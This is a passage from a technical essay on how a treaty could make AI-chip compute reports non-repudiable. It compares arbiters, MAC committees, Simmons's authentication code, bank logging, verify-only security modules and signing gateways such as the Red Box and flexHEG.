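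- A request might have a good tag for the primary and bad tags for so many others that it gets stuck. The primary can cancel the request, and from then on accepts only signed requests from that client.
- A request might have good tags for the other replicas and a bad one for the primary, which then looks faulty when it ignores the request. Replicas therefore accept a repeated request only if the client has signed it.

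The system also needs signatures when the primary fails, since the replicas then have to prove to one another what they accepted. The replicas ask the original senders to sign copies of their earlier messages. A replica that holds messages from 2f + 1 senders can get at least f + 1 signatures, because no more than f senders are dishonest.

The system, known as PBFT, remained fragile even with these defences. In *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Failures*, Clement, Marchetti and colleagues measured its throughput at about 62,000 operations a second in the best case and zero with one faulty client.

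A treaty council could borrow the rule about endorsements. Suppose T's tag is bad, but T believes that at most 16 of the council's 51 members would lie for M. If 17 members declare that their tags are good, at least one of them is telling the truth and the chip did make the report. A state with no key, which learns nothing from the tags themselves, could reason in the same way. However, Castro and Liskov assume that replicas fail independently, and governments belong to alliances. If M leads an alliance of 20 council members, 17 declarations may mean very little. (The next section covers committees that turn such declarations into signatures.)

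The fallback to signatures is harder to apply to chips. It suits replicas because they can sign, but signing every message would mean doing so thousands of times a second. A chip that reports once a week doesn't have that load, so if it can sign at all, it should sign every report from the start.

### Why H may want reports that nobody can pass on

Non-transferability may help to get H's agreement, though a designer might regard it as a defect to remove. Heaton's *Off-The-Record Messaging part 2* gives an everyday example. If somebody leaks an e-mail in which you plan a bank robbery, you can say that they made it up, and they can prove otherwise only if you signed it.

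M would learn more from hourly counts than from weekly totals, but hourly counts would also do more damage if they leaked. H may agree to provide them if it can disown any that leak, and M may well prefer detailed reports it cannot publish to vague ones it can. Inspectors might benefit too, given Mukhortova and Afonin's worry that the inspected state could use signed readings to blackmail them.

The protection is limited because people can believe a report without proof. Heaton concedes that the public or a judge might accept the leaker's word anyway. If a spy copies the reports from M's own archive, the spy's government will probably believe them, since M had no reason to store forgeries there. Jakobsson and colleagues similarly note that a third party who considers the verifier thoroughly honest will still be convinced by the proof. They propose encrypting the proof so that only the verifier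 can read it, which protects it from eavesdroppers but not from a leak by the verifier.

Adding verifiers weakens the protection further. Suppose M leaks a report to a newspaper, and an official from another state on the council later gives the newspaper that state's key. If the report passes the check with that key, the newspaper knows that M did not invent it alone. Damgård and colleagues show that no scheme can both prevent this and stop verifiers from deceiving one another.

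H also gives up some protection, because if M falsely accuses it in public, H can clear itself only before the named states.

The chip could combine the two methods by signing its weekly total, which the treaty limits, and authenticating the hourly counts only to named verifiers. H could not disown the total, but the hourly counts, which are the figures most likely to embarrass it, would remain deniable.

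## Appointing an arbiter who holds the key

Giving every state its own key becomes impractical when dozens of states want to check reports from chips that cannot sign. The parties can instead give the keys to an arbiter, A, whom both H and M trust to say whether a disputed report is authentic. M no longer has the key, so it cannot forge a tag that A would accept. But A could forge one, so T has to trust A instead of M.

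### What the arbiter does with a report

The procedure might run as follows.

1. A generates a random key for each chip and loads it by cable before H installs the chip. Witnesses from H and M inspect the loading device beforehand and watch A connect it, but nobody except A learns the key. A then sends the chip a nonce and checks the tag that comes back, and all three parties record the chip's serial number.
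2. Each week M chooses a nonce for the chip. The chip sends its report and tag to A through H's network, and H keeps a copy.
3. A checks the tag, the nonce and the counter. If any of them is wrong, A asks for the report again the same day.
4. A sends H, M and T a finding, which gives the chip's identity, the counter, a hash of the report, the time it arrived and the result of the check. M also receives the report itself.
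5. A keeps the report, the tag and the finding, and the other parties keep their copies of the finding.

Suppose M later accuses H over report 57. T hashes the report that M presents and compares the hash with the one in the finding from week 57. If M has changed the count, the hashes will differ. With 42,000 chips, A would receive a report about every 14 seconds, a rate that one ordinary computer could handle.

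A can sign its findings even if the chips cannot sign their reports, because A can run any software. *Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 1997), a non-repudiation framework from two international standards bodies, includes this role, in which a trusted party signs on behalf of whoever took the action. A state that joins the treaty later could then verify A's signatures on old findings, though it would still have to trust A that the chip's tag was valid. Signed findings also protect H, because if A issued two findings with different hashes for report 57, H could show both to anyone and A could not deny issuing either.

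If H does not want A to see the counts, the chip can tag a hash of the report, A can certify the hash, and M can check that the report matches it. The report must include a random value that A never sees, because otherwise A could work out the counts by hashing likely numbers.

### The tokens in ISO/IEC 13888-2

*Information technology — Security techniques — Non-repudiation — Part 2* (ISO/IEC, 2010) sets out a similar procedure for organisations that use only symmetric cryptography. The standard is still in force, and ISO/IEC last confirmed it in November 2021.

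Its basic component is the secure envelope, which consists of some data y and a check value such as a MAC:

SENV(y) = y ‖ MAC(k, y).

Under the definitions in *IT security techniques — Non-repudiation — Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2004), only the trusted third party knows the key to an envelope used as evidence. A would therefore share a key with each chip for communication and keep a separate key to itself for making evidence. Someone who took a chip apart and read out its key still could not forge A's evidence.

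To prove the origin of report 57, the chip sends A a request in an envelope made with the key it shares with A. A checks the request, makes a token with its own key and returns it. The chip then sends M the report and the token. M cannot check the token, so it sends the token to A, which replies that it is valid or invalid. The token identifies the chip, states the policy that applies, the time and the type of evidence, and contains either the report or a hash of it.

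The standards define several tokens, and some of them protect H:

| Token | What it helps to prove | Use in a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The sender created and sent the message | M shows that the chip made report 57 |
| Submission | A delivery service accepted the message | H shows that it handed over report 57 |
| Transport | The delivery service put the message where the receiver could collect it | H shows that report 57 reached M's mailbox |
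| Delivery | The receiver got the message and recognised its content | H shows that M has read report 57 |
| Time stamp | The data existed at a certain time | Either side shows that a report is not a later invention |

The submission token matters because M has to treat a missing report as suspicious. Without the token, M could delete report 57 and accuse H of withholding it. According to ISO/IEC's summary, the 1998 first edition of Part 2 covered submission and transport. The 2010 edition describes mechanisms only for origin, delivery and time stamps, so treaty drafters would have to add a submission token from the general definitions in Part 1.

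The 2010 edition gives three example mechanisms. The first requires proof of origin and makes proof of delivery optional. The second and third require both, and the third also routes the messages through the trusted party. The third suits a treaty best because M cannot collect a report and then refuse to acknowledge it.

T also has to ask A whether a token is valid, both now and in ten years, and could not detect a false answer from the token. DevPath's *Non-Repudiation Using Symmetric Techniques*, a lesson for programmers, states the underlying premise that whatever the arbitrator says is true. This dependence on A is a good reason for A to sign its findings if it can.

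*Information security — Non-repudiation — Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2020) excludes the arbitration of disputes from the scope of the whole series. According to the 1997 framework, adjudication works only if the parties accept the adjudicator's authority, and disputes cannot be resolved unless somebody recorded the evidence beforehand. A treaty would therefore have to say who appoints A, whether A's findings bind anyone, and how long A must keep its records.

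### Simmons's code

At the Eurocrypt conference in 1987, Simmons presented a code in which the arbiter takes part only at the start and if there is a dispute. Its security does not depend on a hash function or on a limit on a cheat's computing power. The sender reports the result of a coin toss, which would be enough for a treaty if heads meant "under the limit" and tails meant "over the limit".

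The code has eight possible messages. With a convenient numbering, messages 1 to 4 mean heads and messages 5 to 8 mean tails. The parties set it up in two steps:

1. M secretly decides which messages it will accept, taking one from each of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8}. This gives M 2^4 = 16 possible rules. M tells A which rule it has chosen.
2. M's rule now accepts two messages for heads and two for tails. A secretly picks one of each for the chip to use, which gives A four choices, and tells only the chip.

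Suppose M accepts 1, 4, 5 and 7, and A gives the chip 4 for heads and 5 for tails. To report heads, the chip sends 4. In a dispute, A upholds a message only if it is one of the two that A gave the chip.

| Who cheats | What the cheat tries to do | What the cheat has to guess | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider | Send M a message before the chip does | Any message that M accepts, which is 4 of the 8 | 1/2 |
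| An outsider | Intercept 4 and replace it with a message for tails | A tails message that M accepts, which is 2 of the 4 | 1/2 |
| The sender | Send a message that M accepts and A will not uphold | Whether M's other message for heads is 1 or 2 | 1/2 |
| M | Invent a message when the chip has sent nothing | Whether A gave the chip 1 or 4 (or 5 or 7) | 1/2 |
| M | Receive 4 and claim to have received tails | Whether A gave the chip 5 or 7 | 1/2 |

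In the chip version of the sender's attack, H has extracted the chip's two messages and wants to send something it can later disown. If M presents message 1, A cannot tell whether M invented it or H guessed it. A rules in H's favor in both cases, so M bears the risk.

A one-in-two chance of successful cheating is too high for practical use, but replacing each pair of messages with a very large set reduces it. M's rule for heads becomes a secret straight line, v = a + bu, calculated in a finite number system with 2^128 elements. M accepts any point (u, v) on this line as heads, and has a second line for tails. A picks one point on each line and gives both to the chip. Someone who knows only one point on a line cannot predict any other, and M, who knows the whole line, does not know which point the chip has. Each of the five attacks then succeeds with probability 2^-128.

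A point takes 32 bytes, the same as an HMAC-SHA-256 tag. The parties can use each pair of lines for only one report, so M and the chip each need 64 bytes of secret data per report. For five years of weekly reports from 42,000 chips, M would need about 700 megabytes. The code shows only which side of the limit the chip was on, but that may be enough for the treaty.

Simmons stressed that the arbiter, A, can say that the sender could have sent a message, but not that he did, because A was not involved when M received it. In the small code, M may have guessed correctly. The larger code practically rules out a lucky guess, but someone might have read the point out of the chip, or A might have leaked it. An arbiter who receives every report can at least testify that report 57 arrived in week 57.

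A also knows M's rule, so it can send M a false message that M is certain to accept. Ernest Brickell and Douglas Stinson responded in 1988 with codes that use several arbiters. In 1990 Yvo Desmedt and Moti Yung described a code that stops the arbiter from impersonating the sender, but they still assumed it would judge disputes honestly. On a chip, a second tag would have much the same effect. If only the chip and M know the key for that tag, A cannot deceive M by itself, though it can still lie to T.

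### How banks settled disputes with shared keys

For years, banks used shared keys for large payments and relied on logs to settle disputes. SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, began operating in the mid-1970s to replace telegraphic transfers. Anderson, Bergadano and colleagues explain in *A New Family of Authentication Protocols* that each pair of corresponding banks exchanged a MAC key by hand. Their messages then crossed a private network with several independently run logging facilities.

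Suppose one bank produces a payment order with a valid tag, and the bank named as its sender denies having sent it. The tag cannot prove which bank made the order, since both have the key. But the logs show whether the order crossed the network and when. The receiving bank could forge the tag, but it would also have to get a false entry into several logs. The log keepers do not need the banks' keys, and without those keys they could not forge a valid order.

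SWIFT later added digital signatures, but Anderson and colleagues write that it apparently signed the MAC tag, so the logs were still necessary. With some older MACs, someone who knows the key can construct a second message with the same tag, so a chip that can sign should sign the whole report.

A treaty could copy this division of labour. M would keep the key, and two or three log keepers would record each report and tag as they left H's data centre. M would confirm within a day that the tag was valid. M could not invent a report months later, because it would not be in the logs, and H could not deny that its line had carried a logged report. H could still claim that M had broken into the line and inserted a forgery, so the log keepers should send H a receipt for every report and give it a few days to object.

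Anderson and colleagues consider third-party logging expensive. For weekly chip reports the data would be tiny, and most of the cost would be guarded premises and staff whom both sides accept. A harder problem is that H and M have no court that both must obey, and either might gain a great deal by corrupting a log. Banks, by contrast, can take a dispute to court and usually know how much money is at stake.

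### A committee instead of one arbiter

A committee can reduce the need to trust any one arbiter, but giving every member a copy of the same key makes matters worse, because a thief then only needs to steal it from the most careless member. *Matrix Signatures* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2008) makes this point and describes a safer method that uses MACs to get the effect of a digital signature.

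Suppose the committee has n members, of whom at most f are dishonest. Each pair of members i and j shares a secret key K_ij. The chip also shares a separate key with each member, as in the scheme with one tag for each state.

1. The chip sends its report to all the members, each with its own tag.
2. A member who finds the tag valid computes n new tags, one for each member's key, and returns them as a row.
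3. M collects rows from at least 2f + 1 members. Together they form a table, the matrix signature, with a row for each member who vouches for the report and a column for each member who may have to check it.
4. To check the report later, T sends it to the committee with the matrix. Member j looks at column j and approves if at least f + 1 of the tags are correct.
5. T accepts the report after 2f + 1 approvals and rejects it after f + 1 refusals.

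In the original design, the sender collects the rows, but M can collect them for the chip because an honest member makes a row only after checking the chip's tag. If at most f members are dishonest, any f + 1 correct tags in an honest member's column include at least one made by that member or by another honest member. Dishonest members cannot make that tag, so the chip must have sent the report.

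A dishonest client could prepare a matrix with enough good columns to pass one check but not the next. To prevent this, each member who approves a matrix also sends back a fresh row. The 2f + 1 fresh rows form a new matrix that every honest member will accept, and T keeps this matrix as evidence. A state that held no key at the time of the report can also use the new matrix, but needs the committee's help to check it.

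The method requires n to be at least 3f + 1, so fewer than a third of the members can be dishonest. Aiyer and colleagues prove that no general scheme built from MACs can tolerate a larger share, even on a perfectly reliable network. The sizes below assume 32-byte tags.

| Members | Dishonest members it can tolerate | Tags in a full matrix | Size for each report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 512 bytes |
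| 7 | 2 | 49 | 1,568 bytes |
| 10 | 3 | 100 | 3,200 bytes |
| 51 | 16 | 2,601 | 83 kilobytes |

A committee of seven looks practical. Its matrices for 42,000 chips would take up 66 megabytes a week, about as much as LMS signatures. The chips would need 294,000 keys in all, compared with 8.1 million if every UN member had its own key for each chip.

Committee members can conspire. Any three of the seven could forge a matrix against H or block a genuine one by refusing to approve it. The treaty might therefore give two seats to H's allies, two to M's and three to states that both sides accept. The scheme tolerates only two conspirators, but it can include four partisan members because only one side should have a reason to lie in any one dispute. M's two allies would need a third member to frame H, as would H's two allies to protect it. This reasoning fails if one of the three neutral states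 depends heavily on either rival.

### How an arbiter can fail

A single arbiter may be corrupt, give in to threats, have its keys stolen or refuse to act. T should count all of these as ways a false report might receive A's approval. Suppose, as before, that T starts out 30% confident that H has cheated, and that M would use a forgery if it could get one approved. If M has a one-in-twenty chance of getting a forgery approved, an approved report raises T's confidence to 89%. If the chance is one in a hundred, T's confidence rises to 97%. Both are much better than the 30% that T is left with after a report from a distrusted M alone. However, T has to estimate the chance of a false approval from A's history and politics.

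The risk of someone stealing the arbiter's keys is easy to underestimate. A million 256-bit keys fill only 32 megabytes, and the keys for 42,000 chips fill 1.3 megabytes. A dishonest employee could copy them in a second without removing the originals, so the theft might go unnoticed.

The consequences depend on who steals the keys. If M has them, it can forge report 57, but A has no record of receiving that version and T has a finding with a different hash. To succeed, M would have to alter the report on its way to A, and H could notice the change by comparing A's finding with its own copy. If H has the keys, it can replace an incriminating report inside its own network before the report reaches A. The tag is valid and the finding matches H's copy, so nobody outside sees a discrepancy. Only a separate source, such as a power meter or a log inside the chip, might reveal the fraud. A's security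 plan should therefore guard against key theft by H at least as much as by M.

| Failure | How it might show | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A approves a forgery from an earlier week | The report does not match the finding that T already holds | Sending findings to every party each week |
| A changes a report before issuing its finding | H sees that the finding does not match its copy | A short period for objections, then a new test of the chip before witnesses |
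| Someone coerces A | Possibly nothing, until a member of staff speaks out | Staff from both sides, and offices in more than one country |
| M steals the keys | M presents a report that A never received | The same weekly findings |
| H steals the keys | A's records show nothing wrong, but power readings do not fit the counts | Separate meters and regular key replacement |
| A refuses to act | A misses its deadline | A substitute named in the treaty, with its own keys |

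H could also falsely claim that thieves had taken all of A's keys and that every incriminating report was therefore suspect. The 1997 framework uses the term "compromised evidence" for evidence that was once satisfactory but has lost the adjudicator's confidence. T's copies of the findings limit the damage, because a theft in week 80 cannot change what A recorded in week 57. H would have to claim that the theft came earlier, but A may be unable to prove when its keys were safe.

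Splitting each key among several holders, so that none can use it alone, would make both theft and coercion harder. A substitute arbiter helps if A refuses to act, but creates another set of keys to steal. The substitute should therefore have its own keys instead of a copy of A's, and each report should carry a second tag made with them.

### Choosing the arbiter

An international agency is the most natural candidate. It can employ people from both rival states, who would watch one another, and it already has a reason to send findings to every member. But its secrets would attract spies. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers after catching them with equipment for breaking into the wireless network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. An agency's members can also stop it from working. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal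 of the UN panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed the following month. So an AI agency should not need both rivals' consent each year to keep its key store open.

The agency could not easily hide a refusal, because others would notice a missed deadline or an expired mandate. Theft of the key, however, might stay hidden for years. Having staff from both sides helps against theft mainly because each side would look for signs that the other had gained access.

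A neutral state could start sooner, because it already has guarded buildings, courts and diplomats. But it trades with both rivals, and its intelligence service has foreign partners. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland that sold cipher machines to governments around the world, and rigged its machines. The Washington Post and two European broadcasters revealed this in 2020. A neutral arbiter could also be compromised for decades without anyone noticing. H and M should therefore have the right to inspect the key store and to change arbiters, although changing arbiters would mean loading new keys into every chip.

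The chip maker is a poor choice as sole arbiter, although it has the technical knowledge and may already know the keys if it loads them at the factory. It normally falls under the jurisdiction of one of the rivals, whose courts or intelligence agencies could order it to approve a false report and forbid it to mention the order. Its key store is also an obvious target for theft. The Intercept reported in 2015, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that British and American intelligence had broken into Gemalto, a large maker of SIM cards, to steal the secret keys inside the cards. Gemalto concluded that the break-in had probably happened and denied that it had led to a massive theft of keys, but could not say for certain what the intruders had taken. A treaty council should not expect a clear answer from a chip maker after a similar break-in.

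Relying on the maker to vouch for signature keys is less risky than making it the arbiter, because it vouches only once and witnesses can watch. An arbiter would have to stay honest and secure for as long as the reports mattered. The maker could still supply engineers to help another arbiter check a chip, or hold one seat on a committee.

An agency that signs its findings and sends them out every week is probably the best of the three for a treaty with many members. Two rivals who cannot agree on an agency might find it easier to agree on a committee of seven, since neither has to trust every member.

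## Using sealed devices that check or re-sign tags

Rival states that cannot agree on a human arbiter may still agree on a machine, because both can take copies of it apart. A sealed device could hold M's copy of the MAC key and check tags without generating them. Alternatively, a device in H's data centre could check each tag and then sign the report, so that T could verify the signature directly. In either case, T would have to trust the device and the procedure that loaded its keys, instead of M.

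### A module that checks tags but never makes them

*Message authentication code*, an archived Wikipedia article, describes an arrangement in which two parties have the same key but only one can make tags. The other party's copy is kept in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that guards keys and, in this case, only checks tags. The article says this is common in finance but cites no source. Banks' modules can at least enforce such a restriction by limiting what each key may do.

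Under a treaty, M would keep the module in its office. Each week M would give it the chips' reports and tags, and the module would output whether each tag is valid. M would be in the position of the adversary in the MAC security game, who never sees the key.

However, the restriction is only a rule that the module follows. To check an HMAC tag, the module has to compute the correct tag and compare the two, so for a moment it holds exactly what M would need for a forgery. The designers have to prevent several leaks:

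- The module must never reveal the tag it computed, even in an error message.
- The comparison must take the same time wherever the first wrong byte is. If M could tell from the delay how many bytes it had guessed correctly, it could find a 32-byte tag one byte at a time, in at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 attempts.
- The module must reject shortened tags. M could guess a one-byte tag in at most 256 attempts.
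- M must authenticate its requests to the chip with a different key. If the module used k for both jobs, M could ask it to tag a "request" worded exactly like report 57.

Banks bind the rule to the key with a key block. The block contains a header giving the key's permitted use, such as checking HMAC tags only, the key encrypted under a master key that stays inside the module, and a MAC over the header and the encrypted key. Before using the key, the module checks this MAC and reads the header. If M changes "verify" to "generate" in the header, the MAC no longer matches and the module refuses the key. An older IBM method mixes a description of the permitted use into the master key before encrypting, so a false description produces a useless key. Both methods fail if the module has a command that exports or relabels keys, or if M can load the same key block into a second module with less strict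 rules.

### Loading the key

The module protects H only if M has no other copy of k. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, by Coram, Hymel and colleagues, describes how easily another copy can arise, using the example of a battery-powered seal that Sandia developed for containers of nuclear material. Staff load secret keys onto the first version of the seal by hand and into the inspectorate's computer separately, so the keys exist outside both machines, where somebody could steal them.

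A treaty could avoid this by having the chip and the module compute k themselves.

1. Delegations from H, M and T meet in a shielded room with the chip and the module.
2. Each delegation enters a secret random number of its own into both devices.
3. Each device hashes the three numbers together to get k, as in the ceremony for enrolling signature keys.
4. The module marks k as verify-only. The chip tags a test message, and the module has to accept it, then reject it after somebody changes one bit.
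5. The delegations order the module to make a tag and confirm that it refuses. They then seal the module and record its serial number.

The refusal in step 5 is weak evidence by itself, because a rigged module could refuse in front of witnesses and obey a secret command later. The equipment that enters the numbers might also record them.

If M later accuses H over report 57, T should not rely on a module kept in M's office for a year, because M could have replaced it with one that approves every report. T needs its own module or one that the parties have kept under joint seal. T's confidence then depends on how the module could have failed. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the maker left M a backdoor, a 1% chance that k leaked at the ceremony, and a 2% chance that M has since extracted k. If these risks are independent, there is about a 5% chance that M can forge reports. As before, suppose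 T is initially 30% confident that H cheated, and M would show T an incriminating report with probability 0.9 if H did. A valid report would then raise T's confidence to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 89%, the same as with an arbiter who can be made to approve one forgery in twenty.

### Who has to inspect the device

H has to be sure that M's module cannot make tags. M has to be sure that the module doesn't accept H's forgeries or reject genuine reports, and T needs both assurances. How to inspect a device so that both sides trust it is an old problem in nuclear verification. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, observe that the host and the monitor will each want to be the last to examine a measuring device before it is used. They also expect each side to forbid any "black box" from the other, meaning a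 part that it does not fully understand.

Their solution starts with the two parties developing the device together. The host then checks several identical copies, and the monitor randomly picks one to use and at least one more to take home and examine. The parties keep the rest as spares under joint seal. For a verify-only module in M's office, M would instead supply and check the copies, and H would choose.

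Suppose M supplies ten modules, and H picks one at random to use and three to take apart. If M has rigged two of the ten, there is a 13% chance that H uses one rigged module and doesn't take the other apart. No other number of rigged modules gives M better odds, and even with two there is a 53% chance that H finds a rigged module among the three. These odds assume that H can recognise a rigged module. Random selection doesn't help if all ten share a flaw too subtle for H to find.

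Simple devices are easier to inspect. *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (Polack, Brubaker and colleagues, 2020) reports that decades of work had put only one radiation detector into use under a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. It was a plain neutron counter that inspectors used under New START to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Earlier trials had shown that states struggle to trust anything with a microprocessor and a lot of embedded software, particularly if the code is proprietary. The paper proposes building equipment from small modules with one job each, with data flowing through them in only one direction. If the two sides supplied alternate modules, each would control what went into and came out of the other's.

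An HMAC checker could be among the simplest devices of this kind. Coram and colleagues note that symmetric cryptography allows simpler electronics, which an inspectorate that distrusts the manufacturer can more easily examine for hidden features.

### A gateway that turns tags into signatures

With the verify-only design, T needs a module to check a tag. A gateway instead checks the tag once, when the report is new, and adds a signature that anyone can check without a module.

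Intel has long used this method inside a single processor. Its SGX feature isolates small programs, called enclaves, from the rest of the machine. An enclave proves its identity to a remote party as follows.

1. The enclave asks the processor for a report addressed to the quoting enclave, a special enclave whose job is to sign.
2. The processor writes a report with a hash of the enclave's code and 64 bytes of the enclave's choice, such as a hash of the distant party's nonce.
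3. The processor adds a MAC tag. It derives the key from a secret of its own and the identity of the quoting enclave, so only the quoting enclave on that processor can obtain the same key.
4. The quoting enclave recomputes the tag. If it matches, the quoting enclave signs the report with its attestation key. The signed version is called a quote.
5. The distant party checks the signature and the certificates that lead back to Intel.

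Intel calls the tagged exchange local attestation because only code on the same processor can check the tag. The quoting enclave has the MAC key and could forge a tag, but this adds no risk because it could sign a false report anyway. The distant party never receives the key, so it cannot forge a report.

For AI chips, one gateway could serve a whole rack. It would share a MAC key with each chip, and M would have none of these keys. Nvidia's NVL72 racks hold 72 chips, so the 42,000 chips in the running example would need 584 gateways. This arrangement would be useful if the chips cannot sign. It still needs a signature algorithm that has survived, but only the gateways have to run it, and the parties can replace a gateway far more easily than 72 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, even SLH-DSA, which is slow, would take about two and a half minutes a week for each rack. Enrolling the gateways'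 public keys before witnesses, at five minutes each, would take 49 hours, compared with 3,500 hours to enroll a key for every chip, though somebody would still have to load the chips' MAC keys.

The gateway should sign the whole report, including the chip's identity and M's nonce. If a tag is wrong, the gateway should sign a notice that the check failed. M would then know that a report had arrived damaged, and H could not falsely blame the damage on a fault in the gateway.

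The MAC keys still need protection from H. If H extracted k from a chip, it could send the gateway a false report with a low count, and the gateway would sign it. M could do much less with a stolen k, because it would have to get a forged report into a gateway inside H's building.

The gateway's own signing key could be protected in the same way as the keys in Coram and colleagues' later seals. From the second generation on, each seal generates its private key internally. If it detects tampering, it destroys that key and switches to a default key, which alerts the inspectorate. But the second generation sent its public key over the host's network, where the host could substitute its own, re-sign altered messages and pass every check. To prevent this, a device controlled by the inspectorate signs the third generation's public key in a secure place before the seal goes to the host. Under an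 AI treaty, witnesses from all sides could do this signing.

Gateways also suit instruments that have no cryptography. Khalsa, Graham and colleagues built the Rainbox for the International Atomic Energy Agency from off-the-shelf parts (*Rainbox Data Security Device*, 2022). It sits between an instrument and the network and can sign or encrypt the instrument's data. Many commercial instruments cannot authenticate their data, so the cable between them and the Rainbox also needs guarding. With an AI chip, a MAC tag would protect the data between the chip and the gateway.

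### The Red Box

The US nuclear verification programme began work on a gateway of this kind for monitoring warheads. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data Through the use of Secret and Public Cryptographic Keys* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes a device called the Red Box, which collected data from a set of sensors and could verify that the data came from authentic equipment before signing them. The signed data went to the host, which could review them and remove secrets before forwarding the rest to the monitor. The design combined secret-key and public-key cryptography and allowed the parties to add or remove sensors.

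The order of these steps is useful for AI chips because H sees everything before M does but cannot alter it without invalidating the signature. In an ordinary scheme, M would have to either receive data that H has not cleared or accept data that H might have changed.

There seems to be no public record of the Red Box after its development stage, and no sign that anyone used it in an inspection. Two of its designers kept working on the underlying problem. In *Adapting the Common Criteria as a Standards-Based Approach for Authentication and Certification*, Benz, Tolk and MacDougall (2017) proposed using an international standard for evaluating the security of computer equipment. In *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, Benz and Tolk (2018) outlined a system in which one party could supply a module that the other would trust even if it contained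 programmable parts. They described this as a continuing challenge after 30 years of research.

*Review and Redaction-Tolerant Image Verification Using Cryptographic Methods* (Hughes, 2021) describes a later method that lets the host redact data without using keys. It divides a photograph into pieces, hashes each one and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. The inspector takes home only the root. If the host later withholds a piece, it supplies that piece's hash instead, and the inspector can still confirm that the other pieces are genuine.

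Hughes, Boydston and colleagues (2023), in *The Hash Box*, built a device, costing about $100, that works on whole files. It reads a memory card, hashes each file, sorts the hashes and hashes the sorted list. Everyone in the room writes down the 32-byte result before the host takes the card away for review. In a test, the team drew a small red circle on a jacket in one photograph, and the result no longer matched.

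A Red Box for AI chips could combine these ideas by signing the root of a hash tree of hourly counts. H could then withhold the counts it considers sensitive without invalidating the signature on the others. Each count would need to be hashed with a random value, or M could guess the withheld counts from their hashes. H should not be allowed to withhold the weekly total. The Hash Box alone would not be enough, because it depends on all parties being present when the data are recorded.

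### The guarantee processor in flexHEG

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is the most ambitious device of this kind for AI. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the hardware itself as the trusted third party, because it is difficult to find an institution that all major powers would trust to inspect AI development. Each AI chip, or a group of chips, would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, which would sit between the chip and the outside world and sign claims about the chip's work. Any attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the signing key. The guarantee processors could also combine their figures, so that H could prove a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the exact amount of computation.

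A guarantee processor could easily do the gateway's job. The AI chip would tag its weekly count with a key that it shares only with the guarantee processor, which would check the tag and sign the report. The guarantee processor could also check whether the count is plausible. A plain gateway cannot do this, so it would sign a wrong count from a faulty chip. In the design that Petrie and Aarne (2025) favour in *Part II* of the same series, all data entering and leaving the chip pass through hardware that the guarantee processor can read, so nobody has to trust the chip's internal operation.

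The same hardware could also serve as a verify-only module. M and T would each receive a guarantee processor in its own sealed enclosure, with no AI chip attached and with published firmware that checks tags but does not make them. But flexHEG firmware is meant to change. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices might have to install an update every three months or disable their chips. Whoever can approve updates can also remove the verify-only rule, so H would need a veto over updates to M's module. H could then use the veto to block a security fix, so the parties might prefer a module whose firmware nobody can change.

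| | Verify-only module | Signing gateway or guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|
| Where it stands | With M, and ideally with T too | In H's data centre |
| What T needs to check a report | A module that T trusts | The gateway's public key |
| Signature algorithm | None | One, in the gateway only |
| Who gains most by extracting the keys | M, which could forge reports against H | H, which could sign false low counts |

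### How close these devices are to use

Petrie and Aarne made deployment by 2027 a design goal because developers planned to build so many data centres before 2030. They estimate that hardware built into the chip would take longer, with one to four years to add the new parts to all leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. Even if a manufacturer had started when they published in April 2025, the changeover would end between late 2028 and early 2033. Adding a separate device to existing chips could be faster, for example by replacing the network card, which already handles traffic between servers.

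A prototype existed in 2025, but it relied on detailed measurements of power use and was not in the chip's data path. In April 2026, Ansari still placed this kind of on-chip metering in the category "requires R&D", for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari also points out that nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's data through another processor reduces performance.

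These judgements concern a device that measures computation. A gateway that only checks tags and signs reports is far less demanding, and something close to it may already be on sale. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. If a treaty needs non-repudiation soon, its parties could put such a module in each rack and leave the guarantee processor for later, though they would still have to rely on the chips' own counters.

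### Who built it, and can both sides look inside

The most serious risk for H is that the maker could keep copies of the keys or build in a hidden way to obtain them. To frame H for a large training run, M would need false reports from hundreds of racks. Stealing keys from that many sealed gateways in H's buildings would be very hard, but a single back door in the design could expose all the keys.

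Petrie and Aarne would therefore publish the design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest running the same instructions on three guarantee processors from different makers and taking a majority vote. H and M could each choose one maker and agree on the third. This makes a hidden flaw in one processor much less dangerous, provided the signing key isn't stored in only one of them.

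The four top-rated modules on the market are hard to reconcile with such openness. Their makers publish little about how the modules resist tampering, since secrecy is part of the defence. Under MacArthur and colleagues' rule, the modules would count as black boxes. H and M could buy several and take some apart, but each might suspect that the maker had given the other the full design.

Flexibility also makes inspection harder. The Hash Box uses a 48 MHz microcontroller with 128 kilobytes of program memory, which Hughes and colleagues chose partly because it leaves little room for hidden functions. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor powerful enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. A rival state could probably examine the microcontroller thoroughly, but a processor that powerful would take much longer to examine and would leave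 more doubt.

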